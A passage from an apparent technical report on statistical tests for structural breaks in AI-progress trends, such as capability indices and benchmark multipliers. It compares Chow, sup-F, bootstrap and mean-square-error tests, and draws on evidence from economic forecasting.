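The size of the errors may also change over time. In the data behind Epoch AI's study of acceleration, the uncertainty interval is 27 points wide for Gopher, a 2021 model, and about 3 points wide for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. Chow's test pools the errors from both sides of the proposed break, so it gives too many false alarms when the shorter side is also the noisier one. Versions of the test that allow for unequal errors rely on large samples. Altansukh and Osborn cite simulations in which these versions also find too many breaks in small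 samples. They suggest testing first whether the average absolute residual changed, then reweighting the data and testing the coefficients again.

The standard sup-F critical values also do not apply to trend lines fitted against release date or the logarithm of frontier training compute, even with hundreds of models. Hansen points out that Andrews assumed the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that their distribution does not change over the sample. Release dates only increase, and the logarithm of frontier training compute has risen for years.

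### A bootstrap for short series of records

A bootstrap replaces the tables with a simulation. The forecaster creates many artificial histories without a break and checks how often the search finds one as large as the break in the real data. The following version deals with most of the problems above:

1. Choose the performance scale, the type of break and the minimum number of models on each side before running any test.
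2. List all major releases by the leading developers, including those that set no record. Pick out the records, search them for a break and save the largest F.
3. Fit one straight line to all the listed releases and save each model's residual. This line represents the null hypothesis.
4. Create an artificial history with the real release dates. Give each model the line's value plus its own residual, multiplied at random by +1 or −1. Use the same sign for models that share a base model, since their errors are probably related.
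5. Pick out the records in the artificial history and repeat the entire search, including the choice of date. Save the largest F. If there are too few records to fit two lines, create another history.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several thousand times. The p-value is one plus the number of artificial values at least as large as the real one, divided by one plus the number of histories.
7. Add a known break to the artificial histories, such as a doubling of the slope, and count how often the search detects it. This gives the power of the test.
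8. To get intervals for the break date and the later slope, simulate from a trend that includes the estimated break, and choose the date afresh each time.

Keeping the real dates in each simulated sample accounts for the trending variable, and keeping the size of each model's residual preserves the noise in early scores. Selecting the records again in each sample reproduces how one record constrains the next. Repeating the search for a break date corrects for having tried many dates.

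When a break is real, the test loses power because a single line fits the data poorly, which makes the residuals too large and the artificial histories too noisy. The procedure also assumes that stable progress follows a straight line. If progress was smoothly curved all along, the test may reject the line and indicate a break.

### TasteVal: a scan over release dates

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models' improvement at designing and interpreting experiments is accelerating. Each model directs a separate coding agent through eight machine-learning research tasks. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed, so a value of 2 means the model needed half as much. The performance multiplier compares final results, regardless of how much of the fixed time budget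 each run used.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted lines to the logarithm of each multiplier for 17 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They computed Chow's F at each release date with at least three models on each side, which gives 12 candidate dates. To judge the largest F, they drew 3,000 artificial series from the residuals of a single line and searched each the same way.

The table compares their p-values with those that would apply if they had chosen the date of the change in advance. The second set is calculated from the F statistics, assuming independent normal errors.

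| Series | Largest F | p-value with a fixed date | Bootstrap p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier against release date | 26.5 | 0.00003 | below 0.001 |
| Compute multiplier against ECI | 14.5 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Performance multiplier against release date | 7.2 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

In the bottom row, the result depends heavily on the method. A forecaster who ignored the search would have found strong evidence of a break in the performance multiplier. One who used Andrews's tables would also have rejected stability at the 5% level, since the test statistic of 7.2 exceeds the critical value of 5.9. But in the bootstrap, about one in eight artificial series without a break produced a statistic at least that large.

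The evidence for a break in the compute multiplier is much stronger. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before GPT-5.2 appeared on 11 December 2025, and every 3.0 months afterwards. The break also appears when the models are ordered by ECI, with a doubling taking 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and 4.6 after. Faster general progress is therefore unlikely to explain all of the change, although the smaller F suggests it explains some.

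The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs behind the scores, the estimated break date was 11 December in 48% of draws, GPT-5.4's release in another 20%, and a nearby release in most of the rest. With the date fixed at 11 December, the 95% interval for the doubling time after the break runs from 2.3 to 4.8 months. Re-estimating the date in every draw widens the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months. Lowering the bottom of the interval from 2.3 to 1.7 months raises the implied growth in a year from 37-fold to about 130-fold.

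The bootstrap for the p-values shuffles residuals between models, so it assumes that all models have errors of similar size. It also treats the errors as independent, though all the models attempted the same eight tasks and results differ greatly between tasks. An F of 26.5 is large enough that the result could withstand considerable error from these assumptions, but the result for the series against ECI, with a p-value of 0.003, is less secure.

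Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the two-line fit on models released after those used to fit it. In their closest check, they dropped the two newest models and repeated the search for a break on resampled scores, and 82% of draws still had a significant break. The break therefore does not depend entirely on those two models, but the check does not measure how well a two-line fit made without them would have predicted their scores, or whether it would have predicted them better than a single line.

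### Epoch AI's hinge in ECI

Epoch AI dated the acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a hinge, two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the lowest residual sum of squares. The fitted slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

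The hinge has a BIC of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line, and an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8. Both criteria favour the hinge, but not overwhelmingly. If the break date counts as three parameters instead of one, the hinge's BIC rises to 52.7, and BIC then favours the single line.

The AIC and BIC values also imply an F statistic of about 10 for the change in slope. If the break date had been fixed in advance, the 5% critical value would be 4.6 and the p-value about 0.007. Searching for the date raises the critical value, but the test results for the candidate dates are so closely related that 10 would probably still be significant if the scores were independent. The scores are records, so they are not independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than this calculation suggests.

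Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the hinge beat the line on BIC in about 80% of the samples. This doesn't show how often the hinge would win if there were no break, because samples drawn from data with an apparent kink will usually contain the kink too, whether it reflects a lasting change or a few lucky scores. A test would need samples from data generated without a break, as in step 4 of the bootstrap.

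The resampling is more useful for showing how uncertain the estimates are. The 90% interval is 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier slope and 13 to 18 for the later one. The speed-up could be from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. The interval for the date of the change in slope runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before o1-preview appeared.

Reasoning models could still be the cause. A hinge model requires the two trend lines to meet, so if scores jumped when reasoning models arrived, the fitted kink would fall too early. With these two slopes, for example, a three-point jump in September 2024 would make the lines cross about five months earlier, in April. The same method dates the 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, which fits the arrival of reasoning models better.

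In this study, Epoch AI compared the hinge only with a straight line. It tested smooth exponential growth later, in its April 2026 comparison of eight curves. Before that comparison, the result was good evidence that the rate had changed but weak evidence that the change was sudden.

### How soon could a forecaster detect a doubling?

Ho and colleagues used simulations to estimate how quickly their method would detect faster progress. In one example, they generated about 600 artificial models spanning ten years, scored each on a quarter of the available benchmarks, and doubled the rate of progress from the start of 2027. They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted their single-break line, mainly to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

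With moderate noise, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. The method did not detect fourfold or eightfold accelerations much sooner than twofold ones.

That speed came with many false alarms. When progress did not accelerate, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate of progress has just doubled, and suppose the method always detects a doubling. With a false alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

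Real data would also accumulate more slowly than in the example, which has 60 models a year, or 15 in three months. Only four models set an ECI record in the first eight months of 2026, so a forecaster using only record scores might wait a year or more for enough data to fit a second line.

On historical data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times the earlier slope. This did not count as a detected acceleration because the threshold was 2. Such ratios are uncertain enough that estimates of 1.95 and 2.05 would be practically the same evidence, but the method would classify them differently.

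### Why "no break found" is weak evidence

Finding no break is stronger evidence of a stable trend when the test has more power. Suppose a forecaster considers a rise from 8 to 12 points a year as likely as no change. In the twelve-model series, Chow's test misses this rise 75% of the time and correctly finds no break in a stable trend 95% of the time. If the test finds no break, the probability of the rise falls only from 50% to 44%. If the forecaster instead considers a doubling to 16 points a year as likely as no change, the same result lowers the probability of the doubling from 50% to about 19%. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a doubling but almost no evidence against the smaller rise.

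Jaffe and Sherburn write that TasteVal's performance multiplier "shows no acceleration", but a p-value of 0.12 supports only the weaker claim that they found no clear evidence of acceleration. The largest F-statistic fell on the same date as the break in the compute multiplier. This match is less notable than it would be for unrelated series, because both multipliers come from the same runs and so share many of the same errors.

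Forecasters can't solve the problem just by accepting weaker evidence of a break, because a false alarm leads them to discard useful early data, as Altansukh and Osborn note. Boot and Pick designed their test for forecasting, to detect breaks large enough that ignoring them would make the forecast worse.

A confidence interval for the change in slope is more informative than a test result alone. In the twelve-model series, the 95% interval extends about 5 points a year on either side of the estimate, even if the forecaster knows when the hinge occurred. If the earlier rate was 8 points a year and the estimated change is zero, the forecaster still cannot rule out a current rate of about 3 or 13 points a year.

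## What a test result implies for forecast error

A forecaster can predict more accurately by ignoring a real break, as in the twelve-model series. Forecasters therefore need to work out the expected forecast error a test result implies before using the result to choose a trend line.

### Breaks without worse forecasts, and worse forecasts without breaks

Rossi supports her claim that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance with four theoretical examples. In each, an outcome y depends on a predictor x:

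y = β·x + ε

where ε is noise. In her first example, x varies around zero and the forecaster ignores it, always predicting that y will be zero. The expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus β² times the variance of x. If β doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of x falls from 4 to 1, the second term is 4 both before and after. The parameter has changed, but the forecasts are exactly as accurate as they were.

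Her second example compares two forecasters. One estimates β from the last R observations and the other still predicts zero. In the simple case where x is always 1, they do equally well whenever the next value of β is

m/2 + s²/(2·R·m)

where m is the average β over those R observations and s² is the variance of the noise. With R = 25, s² = 25 and m = 2, this value is 1.25. The first forecaster's squared error, leaving out the noise in the new outcome, is (2 − 1.25)² for using an outdated β plus 25/25 for estimating it imprecisely, or 1.56 in total. The second forecaster's is 1.25², which is also 1.56. As long as β keeps moving along such a path, neither forecaster gains an advantage.

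The other two examples hold β constant, so a stability test on β would correctly detect no change, but x becomes more variable. The forecaster who always predicts zero makes larger errors. The errors of a forecaster who predicts the average of recent outcomes also grow relative to those of one who knows β and uses x.

A break in a compute trend can also add little forecast error until developers train much larger models. Suppose a benchmark score rises 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, then the slope halves to 10, with the old and new lines crossing at 10^26 FLOP. If developers train their next models with roughly 0.8 to 1.25 times that amount, the break makes the old line wrong by at most 1 point. If scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, the MSFE rises from 9 to at most 10. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the old line is 10 points too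 high.

In the reverse case, the intercept and slope stay fixed, but forecasts get much worse because the compute figures are less accurate. The forecaster applies a correct line, with a slope of 20, to new models whose compute outsiders have to estimate. If the estimates have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the true values, the typical forecast error is about 6.5 points, including the same 3-point scatter. If they have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 10, the error is about 12.5 points. A slowdown in compute growth, as described earlier, can also make forecasts from a compute-only line inaccurate.

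Rossi concludes that people who care about forecasting performance should evaluate forecasts directly instead of testing parameters. Her first two examples work only if changes offset each other exactly, which would be a coincidence in real data. They therefore show that a break can be harmless but give little evidence of how often that happens. The examples with constant parameters don't depend on such a coincidence.

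### When the in-sample test is the better tool

Forecast errors are an inefficient source of evidence about the parameters themselves. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objects that much of the later literature used the test he and Roberto Mariano designed for comparing forecasts to compare models, for which simpler and more compelling full-sample methods exist. Rossi acknowledges that a researcher interested in a specific feature of a model, such as parameter instability, may lose power by looking only at forecasts.

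In a short series, holding back models to score forecasts can make a change in slope much harder to estimate. Suppose a series has 16 equally spaced models with scatter σ around a trend that changes slope after the tenth, and the forecaster knows when the change occurred. With all 16 models, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is 0.23σ per step. Holding back the last four leaves only two models from after the change and raises the standard error to 0.62σ per step.

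In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) agree that out-of-sample comparisons have little power for testing parameters. But they defend using these comparisons to judge forecasts, because a complicated model has an unfair advantage on the data used to fit it. In their setup, k useless predictors reduce the sum of squared errors by k·σ² on average in the fitted sample and increase it by k·σ² on new data. The larger model therefore forecasts new data better only if its extra predictors help enough to outweigh the added estimation error.

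Their simulations show how much out-of-sample testing protects against a search for a good fit. They generated 50 observations that no predictor could explain and tried every model with four predictors from a pool. A single such model had a 5% chance of beating the correct model by a certain margin in sample, but reaching that chance out of sample required picking the best of 4,845 models. If a forecaster has tried many shapes of trend, success on later data is therefore more impressive than a close fit. However, Hansen and Timmermann warn that choosing the split date after seeing the results can more than quadruple a 5% false-alarm rate.

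### The one-standard-error rule

For a hinge at a known date, the forecaster can calculate how large a change must be before modelling it reduces expected error. As before, the hinge adds d·max(0, t − τ) to the straight line, with d the change in slope at date τ. Because max(0, t − τ) is zero before the hinge and then rises, a straight line can imitate part of it. Fit a line to that term over the sample dates and let r(t) be the part the line fails to match. Let r₀ be the same gap at the forecast date, when the line is extended that far. Least squares then gives

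hinge forecast = single-line forecast + d̂·r₀

where d̂ is the estimated change in slope. If the errors are independent and have the same variance, d̂ is uncorrelated with the single-line forecast, so the variances of the two parts simply add.

The single line leaves out the change and has a bias of −d·r₀. The hinge has no bias, but estimating d adds r₀² × Var(d̂) to the variance. Modelling the hinge lowers the expected squared error only if

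d²·r₀² > r₀² × Var(d̂)

Cancelling r₀² and taking square roots gives |d| > SE(d̂), so the true change in slope must be larger than one standard error of its estimate.

Because r₀ cancels, the break-even change is the same for a forecast of the next model and for one several years ahead. But the extra error from choosing wrongly depends on the distance, since r₀ grows with it. The rule also holds for a jump with no change in slope, or for any other single term added to the line.

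An ordinary test at the 5% level instead rejects stability when the estimated change, d̂, is about two standard errors from zero. *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression* (Wallace, 1972) criticises the usual F test for not capturing the trade-off between bias and variance. However, the rule cannot be applied by checking whether d̂ exceeds one standard error, because it concerns the true change, d. An estimate of 1.2 standard errors is compatible with a true change of zero and with one of three standard errors.

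### Sixteen models and a change after the tenth

In the 16-model series, number the releases 1 to 16, put the hinge at 10 and forecast the score at 20, four steps after the last model. The squared distances of the dates from their average of 8.5 sum to 340, so the variance of the single line's forecast is

σ² × (1/16 + 11.5²/340) = 0.45σ²

The squared values of r(t) sum to 19.3, which gives d̂ a standard error of σ/√19.3, or 0.228σ per step. At the forecast date, r₀ is 4.54. The hinge therefore adds 4.54²σ²/19.3 = 1.07σ², for a total variance of 1.52σ².

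A forecaster who starts again with a separate line through the last six models has a variance of

σ² × (1/6 + 6.5²/17.5) = 2.58σ²

This restart forecasts more accurately than the single line when d² × 4.54² is more than 2.58σ² − 0.45σ², that is, when the slope changes by more than 0.321σ per step. Each variance in the table includes the new model's scatter, σ², and the table also shows how often a test at the 5% level would reject stability.

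| True slope change per step | Single line | Hinge | Restart | 5% test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45σ² | 2.52σ² | 3.58σ² | 5% |
| 0.228σ | 2.52σ² | 2.52σ² | 3.58σ² | 17% |
| 0.321σ | 3.58σ² | 2.52σ² | 3.58σ² | 29% |
| 0.5σ | 6.61σ² | 2.52σ² | 3.58σ² | 59% |

The rejection rates assume that the forecaster knows σ. If σ is estimated from the residuals, which have 13 degrees of freedom, the rate in the second row is about 15%. In both cases, the test detects the change only about one time in six when the change is just large enough for the hinge to reduce forecast error.

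If models arrive quarterly and σ is 1.5 ECI points, the hinge improves the forecast once the trend has sped up or slowed down by 1.4 points a year, but the test does not reject stability until the estimated change reaches about 3.0 points a year.

The restart always forecasts worse than the hinge here, because the two true lines meet and the restart estimates an extra parameter for a jump that did not happen. If the trend also jumped by more than about 1.1σ at the break, the restart would forecast better. This is a reason to decide in advance whether the event should have caused a jump as well as a change in slope.

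The same rule holds for the earlier made-up series of twelve models. The slope in that series rises from 8 to 10 points a year, a change slightly smaller than its standard error of 2.2 points a year. A hinge would have an expected squared error of 5.68, between 5.29 for the full-sample line and 8.33 for the post-break line. If the slope rose to 12 points a year instead, the hinge's expected squared error would still be 5.68, but it would be lower than that of either line.

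### Testing for a break large enough to matter

The null hypothesis is usually that nothing changed, but a forecaster can instead test the null that the change is no larger than the break-even size. Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace introduced mean-square-error tests of this kind in 1968. *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models* (1977) describes these tests and extends them to errors that are correlated or have unequal variances. The extension relies on large samples, so it offers limited help when the data are a few record scores.

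Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, apply the idea to the choice between the full-sample and post-break forecasts. Their standardized break size, ζ (zeta), is

ζ = squared bias of the full-sample forecast / extra variance of the post-break forecast

The two forecasts have the same expected squared error when ζ = 1, and the post-break forecast is better when ζ exceeds 1. In the 16-model example, ζ for the restart reaches 1 at a slope change of 0.321σ. For a hinge, the corresponding ratio is (d/SE)², so setting ζ = 1 gives the same one-standard-error rule as before.

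A change in a plain average shows where the formula comes from. Suppose T observations have scatter σ, and their mean shifts by Δ after a share p of them. The average of the full sample misses the current mean by p·Δ. Using only the later observations removes this bias but raises the variance from σ²/T to σ²/[(1 − p)·T]. Dividing the squared bias by the extra variance gives

ζ = T·p·(1 − p)·Δ²/σ²

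With 100 observations and a shift halfway through, ζ = 1 when Δ is 0.2σ.

Boot and Pick estimate ζ from the difference between the forecasts from the earlier and later coefficients. Only some changes in the coefficients affect the forecast. In the compute example where the lines cross at 10^26 FLOP, the slope halves, but the difference at 10^26 is zero, so ζ is zero too, even though the same break would look large in a test on the slope alone.

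If ζ is 1, the test statistic exceeds 7.00 (about 2.65 standard errors) in 5% of large samples. The usual critical value, for a null of no break, is 3.84 (about 1.96 standard errors). *Operational Techniques and Tables for Making Weak MSE Tests for Restrictions* (Goodnight and Wallace, 1972) tabulates critical values for small samples. For a hinge with 13 degrees of freedom, the value is roughly 8.7 (2.95 standard errors).

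In the 16-model example, modelling the hinge improves the forecast if the true change is above 0.23σ per step. An estimate above 0.49σ is significant evidence of some change, but the estimate must reach about 0.67σ to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the single line forecasts at least as well.

### What an unknown date adds

The post-break forecast gets worse when the forecaster also has to estimate the break date. An estimate that is too late discards useful observations, and one that is too early includes some from the old regime. The break therefore has to be larger before discarding the earlier data improves the forecast. Boot and Pick found the thresholds by simulation, searching for the break date over the middle 70% of the sample. The table lists them as √ζ, the size of the break in standard deviations, and converts them to the shift in a plain average of 100 observations.

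| Position of the break in the sample | Break-even √ζ | Shift needed in an average of 100 observations | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.99 | 0.84σ | 23.71 |
| 25% | 2.55 | 0.59σ | 20.99 |
| 50% | 1.95 | 0.39σ | 16.74 |
| 75% | 1.43 | 0.33σ | 13.30 |
| 85% | 1.18 | 0.33σ | 11.37 |

Andrews's critical value for the null of no break is 8.85 wherever the break is, so a statistic of 12 would reject stability in every row. It would also reject equal forecast accuracy if the estimated break were 85% of the way through the sample, but if the break were at 15%, it would be only about half the value required.

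Early breaks have to be larger partly because the search for the break date is restricted. If the true break is 15% of the way through the sample, the search cannot choose an earlier date, so any error makes the post-break sample too short. If the break is at 85%, the search cannot choose a later date, so any error adds a few pre-break observations, which can reduce the variance by more than they add in squared bias.

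The break-even size and the critical value also depend on how wide a range of dates is searched for the break. Boot and Pick's *Online appendix to "Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?"* (2019) widens the search to the middle 90% of the sample. For a break halfway through, this raises the break-even size from 1.95 to 2.53 and the critical value from 16.74 to 21.07. A forecaster who can rule out some dates beforehand can therefore justify modelling a smaller break.

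The test still misses many breaks that are large enough to matter for forecast accuracy. In simulations with 480 observations and no persistence, the version in the table rejected only 16% to 24% of the time when √ζ was one unit above break-even and about half the time when it was two units above.

*Do structural breaks matter when forecasting?*, a summary for general readers, says forecasters should probably worry less about breaks than they do. The high break-even sizes support this when the break is early and its date is unknown. They support it much less for trends in frontier AI, where forecasters usually worry about recent changes, which often have an obvious candidate date.

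### Why the tables do not fit a trend

The formula based on actual variances works for any known break date, including when the trend is fitted against release date. The tables for unknown break dates assume that an observation before the break carries about as much information as one after it. This is reasonable for a predictor that fluctuates around a stable average, but it fails for release dates and for log compute that keeps rising.

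The precision of a trend's slope depends on how spread out the dates are. The squared distances from the average date sum to 340 for all 16 models and to 17.5 for the last six, so the slope from the last six has about 19 times the variance of the slope from all 16. Counting observations alone would give a ratio of 16/6, which is less than three. The forecast date lies outside the sample, where small errors in the slope have the largest effect.

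These differences are large enough to reverse a decision. For the restart in the 16-model example, the simplified version of Boot and Pick's formula gives a break-even change of 0.14σ per step, while the exact calculation gives 0.32σ. A forecaster who trusted the simplified version would switch to the last six models after a change of 0.2σ per step, which would increase the expected forecast error.

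Boot and Pick's theory also builds on Andrews's result for stationary predictors, so a trend needs its own critical values. The bootstrap described earlier can supply them if the forecaster simulates histories with a break instead of histories without one. The break must be exactly large enough to make the two forecasts equally accurate, allowing for error in the estimated break date. That size depends on when the break occurs, so the simulation has to be repeated for each candidate date. The 95th percentile of the largest statistic then replaces the value in the table.

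### The losses behind the null hypothesis

Boot and Pick's null makes the full sample the default. If the two forecasts are equally good, the forecaster will switch to the post-break line only 5% of the time, but the test sets no such limit on how often the forecaster keeps the full sample when switching would help. This default makes sense if switching needlessly is much worse than failing to switch, but there is no reason to think so under squared error.

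The next table shows what happens in the 16-model example when the forecaster uses the hinge only if the squared ratio of the estimated change to its standard error exceeds a cut-off. As before, σ and the date are assumed to be known.

| Rule | No change | Change of 0.228σ | Change of 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the single line | 1.45σ² | 2.52σ² | 6.61σ² |
| Use the hinge above 7.00 | 1.53σ² | 2.70σ² | 5.45σ² |
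| Use the hinge above 3.84 | 1.75σ² | 2.80σ² | 4.09σ² |
| Use the hinge above 2 | 2.06σ² | 2.74σ² | 3.16σ² |
| Always use the hinge | 2.52σ² | 2.52σ² | 2.52σ² |

With the strictest cut-off, the forecaster loses almost nothing if the trend was stable, but has more than twice the hinge's expected squared error if the slope changed by 0.5σ. An unnecessary hinge adds a loss of at most 1.07σ² at this forecast distance, while the loss from ignoring a change grows with the square of the change. The test usually detects very large changes, however.

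In the middle column, where the line and the hinge are equally good, every rule that relies on a test does worse than always using the line or always using the hinge. This is because the forecaster adopts the hinge only in samples where the estimated change happens to be large. When the true change is this size, estimates that pass the 3.84 cut-off average about 2.5 times the true change.

One way to set the cut-off is to minimise the largest loss that a better choice could have avoided. *The optimal size of a preliminary test of linear restrictions* reports that this gives a critical value of about two for the F statistic, regardless of the degrees of freedom. For a single term, that corresponds to an estimate of about 1.4 standard errors. The AIC threshold is close to this. With 16 models and a known date, AIC selects the hinge when the estimate is above about 1.3 standard errors, and BIC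 does so above about 1.6. The paper also shows that the result does not hold when the regression omits relevant variables, as a regression on compute alone normally does.

The forecaster can also choose between the hinge and the line using beliefs held before the test. If the average squared change under those beliefs is larger than the squared standard error, always using the hinge has a lower expected error than always using the line. In the quarterly example with a scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.37 points a year, which gives a square of 1.87. If the forecaster thinks a new training method either raised the trend by 4 points a year or left it unchanged, the average squared change is 16 times the probability of a rise. The hinge is then the better choice if that probability is above about 12%.

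For some forecasters, such as those deciding when safeguards must be ready, predicting too little progress may be much worse than predicting too much. Squared error and two-sided tests, however, treat both directions the same.

### What a pass or a rejection justifies

If a trend passes the stability test, it is reasonable to keep the single line as a working assumption, but not to treat its slope as known. In the 16-model example, a slope change of 0.321σ passes the 5% test 71% of the time, even though adding a hinge at the right date would reduce the expected squared error by 30%. Even when the estimated change is zero, a true change of up to 0.49σ per step remains plausible. A change of 0.49σ would put the single line's forecast four steps ahead 2.2σ away from the true trend, or 3.4 points if the scatter (σ) is 1.5 points.

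When a test rejects stability, it is reasonable to doubt that one line describes the whole sample. Before changing the forecast, the forecaster still has to compare how far the break moves the predicted score with the variance added by estimating the break. The break may barely affect predictions at the compute levels developers will use next, or it may be so early that estimating its date adds more error than ignoring it would. When the break does matter, the new slope estimate probably exaggerates the change, especially if the test only just rejected stability. Extending that slope in full can then replace a forecast that is too low with one that is too high.

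## How break tests have served forecasters in other fields

Economists have tested large collections of real-world series for breaks and compared forecasts that allow for breaks with forecasts that ignore them. Breaks are common, but allowing for them usually changes forecast errors by only a few per cent and sometimes increases them. Forecasting technology costs is more like forecasting AI trends, because the series are short and forecasters extend them many years ahead. The main study of those costs does not model breaks and counts their effects as part of the forecast error.

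### Common breaks and small gains

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, such as industrial production, prices and interest rates. They converted most series to monthly changes, which removed the trends. They then predicted each series from its own last six values, and again from those values plus the last six of one other series, which gave 5,700 pairs.

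A version of the sup-F test rejected stability at the 5% level for half of the single series, including every interest rate and inflation series. At the 10% level, it rejected stability for about 60% of the 5,700 pairs, and a test for gradually drifting coefficients rejected it for more than 70%. The pairs share series, so their results are far from independent, but only about 10% should have failed if all the relations had been stable. CUSUM tests rejected stability much less often, which suggested that shifts in the average level were not the main cause of the instability.

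Stock and Watson then compared sixteen models for forecasting each pair one month ahead. The models kept their coefficients fixed, re-estimated them every month on all the data so far, used only a moving window of recent data, or let the coefficients drift. Fixed or re-estimated coefficients gave the lowest MSFE in 57% of the pairs. Two-series models with drifting coefficients did so in only 10%, typically by a small margin.

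In a small fraction of cases, however, the models with fixed coefficients forecast quite poorly, while those with re-estimated or drifting coefficients did well. Regular refitting therefore gave some protection against the worst failures without the need to model the instability.

This comparison doesn't show what happens when a forecaster uses a break test to choose the data, because Stock and Watson ran every model on every pair regardless of the test results.

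### Acting on a stricter test

Boot and Pick used break tests to choose how much past data went into each forecast. They forecast 130 monthly US series one month ahead from July 1970 to October 2015, each time starting from a window of the previous 120 months. They used an AR(1) model, which predicts a series from its last value, and an AR(6) model, which uses the last six. They tested every window for a break in the intercept with Andrews's sup-F test and with their own test, which looks for breaks large enough to make the full-window forecast worse. If a test found a break, the forecast used only the data after it. Otherwise it used all 120 months.

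| Model | Windows with a break, standard test | Windows with a break, Boot and Pick's test | Reduction in squared error from using Boot and Pick's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 21.9% | 10.2% | 5.2% |
| AR(6) | 11.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |

Half or more of the breaks that the standard test found were therefore too small, or too early in the window, to be worth acting on. The 2008 financial crisis shows how a break loses importance as it ages. Just after the crisis, the two tests found breaks in similar numbers of series. From 2010, Boot and Pick's test found breaks in far fewer series, while the standard test kept finding many.

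The reductions in the last column cover only the windows in which at least one test found a break. If those windows made up a quarter of the total and had average-sized errors, the 5.2% gain would shrink to about 1.3% over all forecasts. The gains were larger for interest and exchange rates (12.2% with the AR(1) model and 14.9% with the AR(6)) than for consumption and orders (2.2% and 4.4%).

Both of the forecasts behind these percentages use a test to decide whether to drop old data. The stricter test leads forecasters to drop data less often, which could account for its whole advantage. Boot and Pick's results are therefore good evidence that forecasters should require more than ordinary significance before dropping old data, but not that acting on the remaining breaks beats ignoring all of them. The application also covers only breaks in the intercept, whereas a forecaster of AI progress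 worries mainly about breaks in the slope.

### How the size and type of break matter

Nobody knows the true break in a real series, so Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, simulated series in which they set the break themselves. In these series, the outcome depends on its own previous value and the previous value of a predictor. For each case, they generated 5,000 series, searched each for breaks with Bai and Perron's method, chose the number of breaks by BIC, and forecast one step ahead from the data after the last break found.

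The table gives the change in MSFE compared with using all the data, for series of 100 observations.

| What changes | Break after 25 observations | After 50 | After 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.7% | +1.7% | +1.7% |
| Effect of the predictor rises from 1 to 1.5 | −4.3% | −13.8% | −13.7% |
| Effect of the predictor rises from 1 to 2 | −28.1% | −51.3% | −60.0% |
| Standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 4 | +3.6% | +10.4% | +20.7% |

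Testing for a break raised forecast error only slightly when nothing had changed and reduced it substantially when a coefficient had changed a lot. For the smaller change, a forecaster who didn't know the break date missed about half of the possible reduction in error when the break came early or late. Knowing the date would have cut the error by 8.9% after an early break and by 25.0% after a late one.

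Break tests look much more useful in these simulations than on real economic series, partly because the simulated breaks are large. Pesaran and Timmermann call the rise in the predictor's coefficient from 1 to 1.5 small, but the predictor has a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the change typically moves the outcome by 1.15 times the standard deviation of the noise. The simulations also leave at least 25 observations after the break for estimating the new coefficients.

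In the last row, the coefficients never change but the early data are less noisy, so a forecaster who drops those data loses the best evidence about the coefficients. ECI's early scores are instead less certain than its later ones, which gives more reason to drop old data under Pesaran and Timmermann's formulas. But when Pesaran and Timmermann halved the standard deviation of the noise and kept the coefficients stable, forecasts that relied on a break search were still up to 0.8% worse than those from the full sample.

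Forecasts further ahead are rarer in this literature. Kruse (2010), in *Forecasting autoregressive time series under changing persistence*, simulated series of 150 observations and forecast them from 1 to 25 steps ahead. The series changed in persistence, which is how long the effect of a shock lasts. In some series, shocks had permanent effects at first and temporary ones later, and in others the order was reversed.

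When persistence fell, forecasts that took the break into account did better, and strategies that used Bai and Perron's method did nearly as well as one that assumed the fall in advance. When persistence rose so that shocks became permanent, the best forecast in every setting repeated the last observed value. That forecast uses no older data, so the break date doesn't affect it. Their method also found a break in about 19% of series whose shocks had been permanent throughout, but Kruse reports that these false detections hardly affected the forecasts.

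### Real series with no consistent winner

In *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared eight models with breaks with a similar number without them, using 39 quarterly and 21 monthly US series from 1959 to 2011. They forecast roughly the last 60% of each series. About three quarters of the series had at least one break.

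The best break model had a lower root mean squared error than the best no-break model in 85% of the quarterly series one quarter ahead, in 77% a year ahead, and in 67% of the monthly series. The differences were nearly always below 5%. The six quarterly series with larger differences a year ahead all favoured break models, which suggests breaks may matter more at longer horizons. But no single break model was consistently best. One quarter ahead, the four families of break models were best in 12, 10, 8 and 3 series, and a forecaster would have had to pick the right one in advance.

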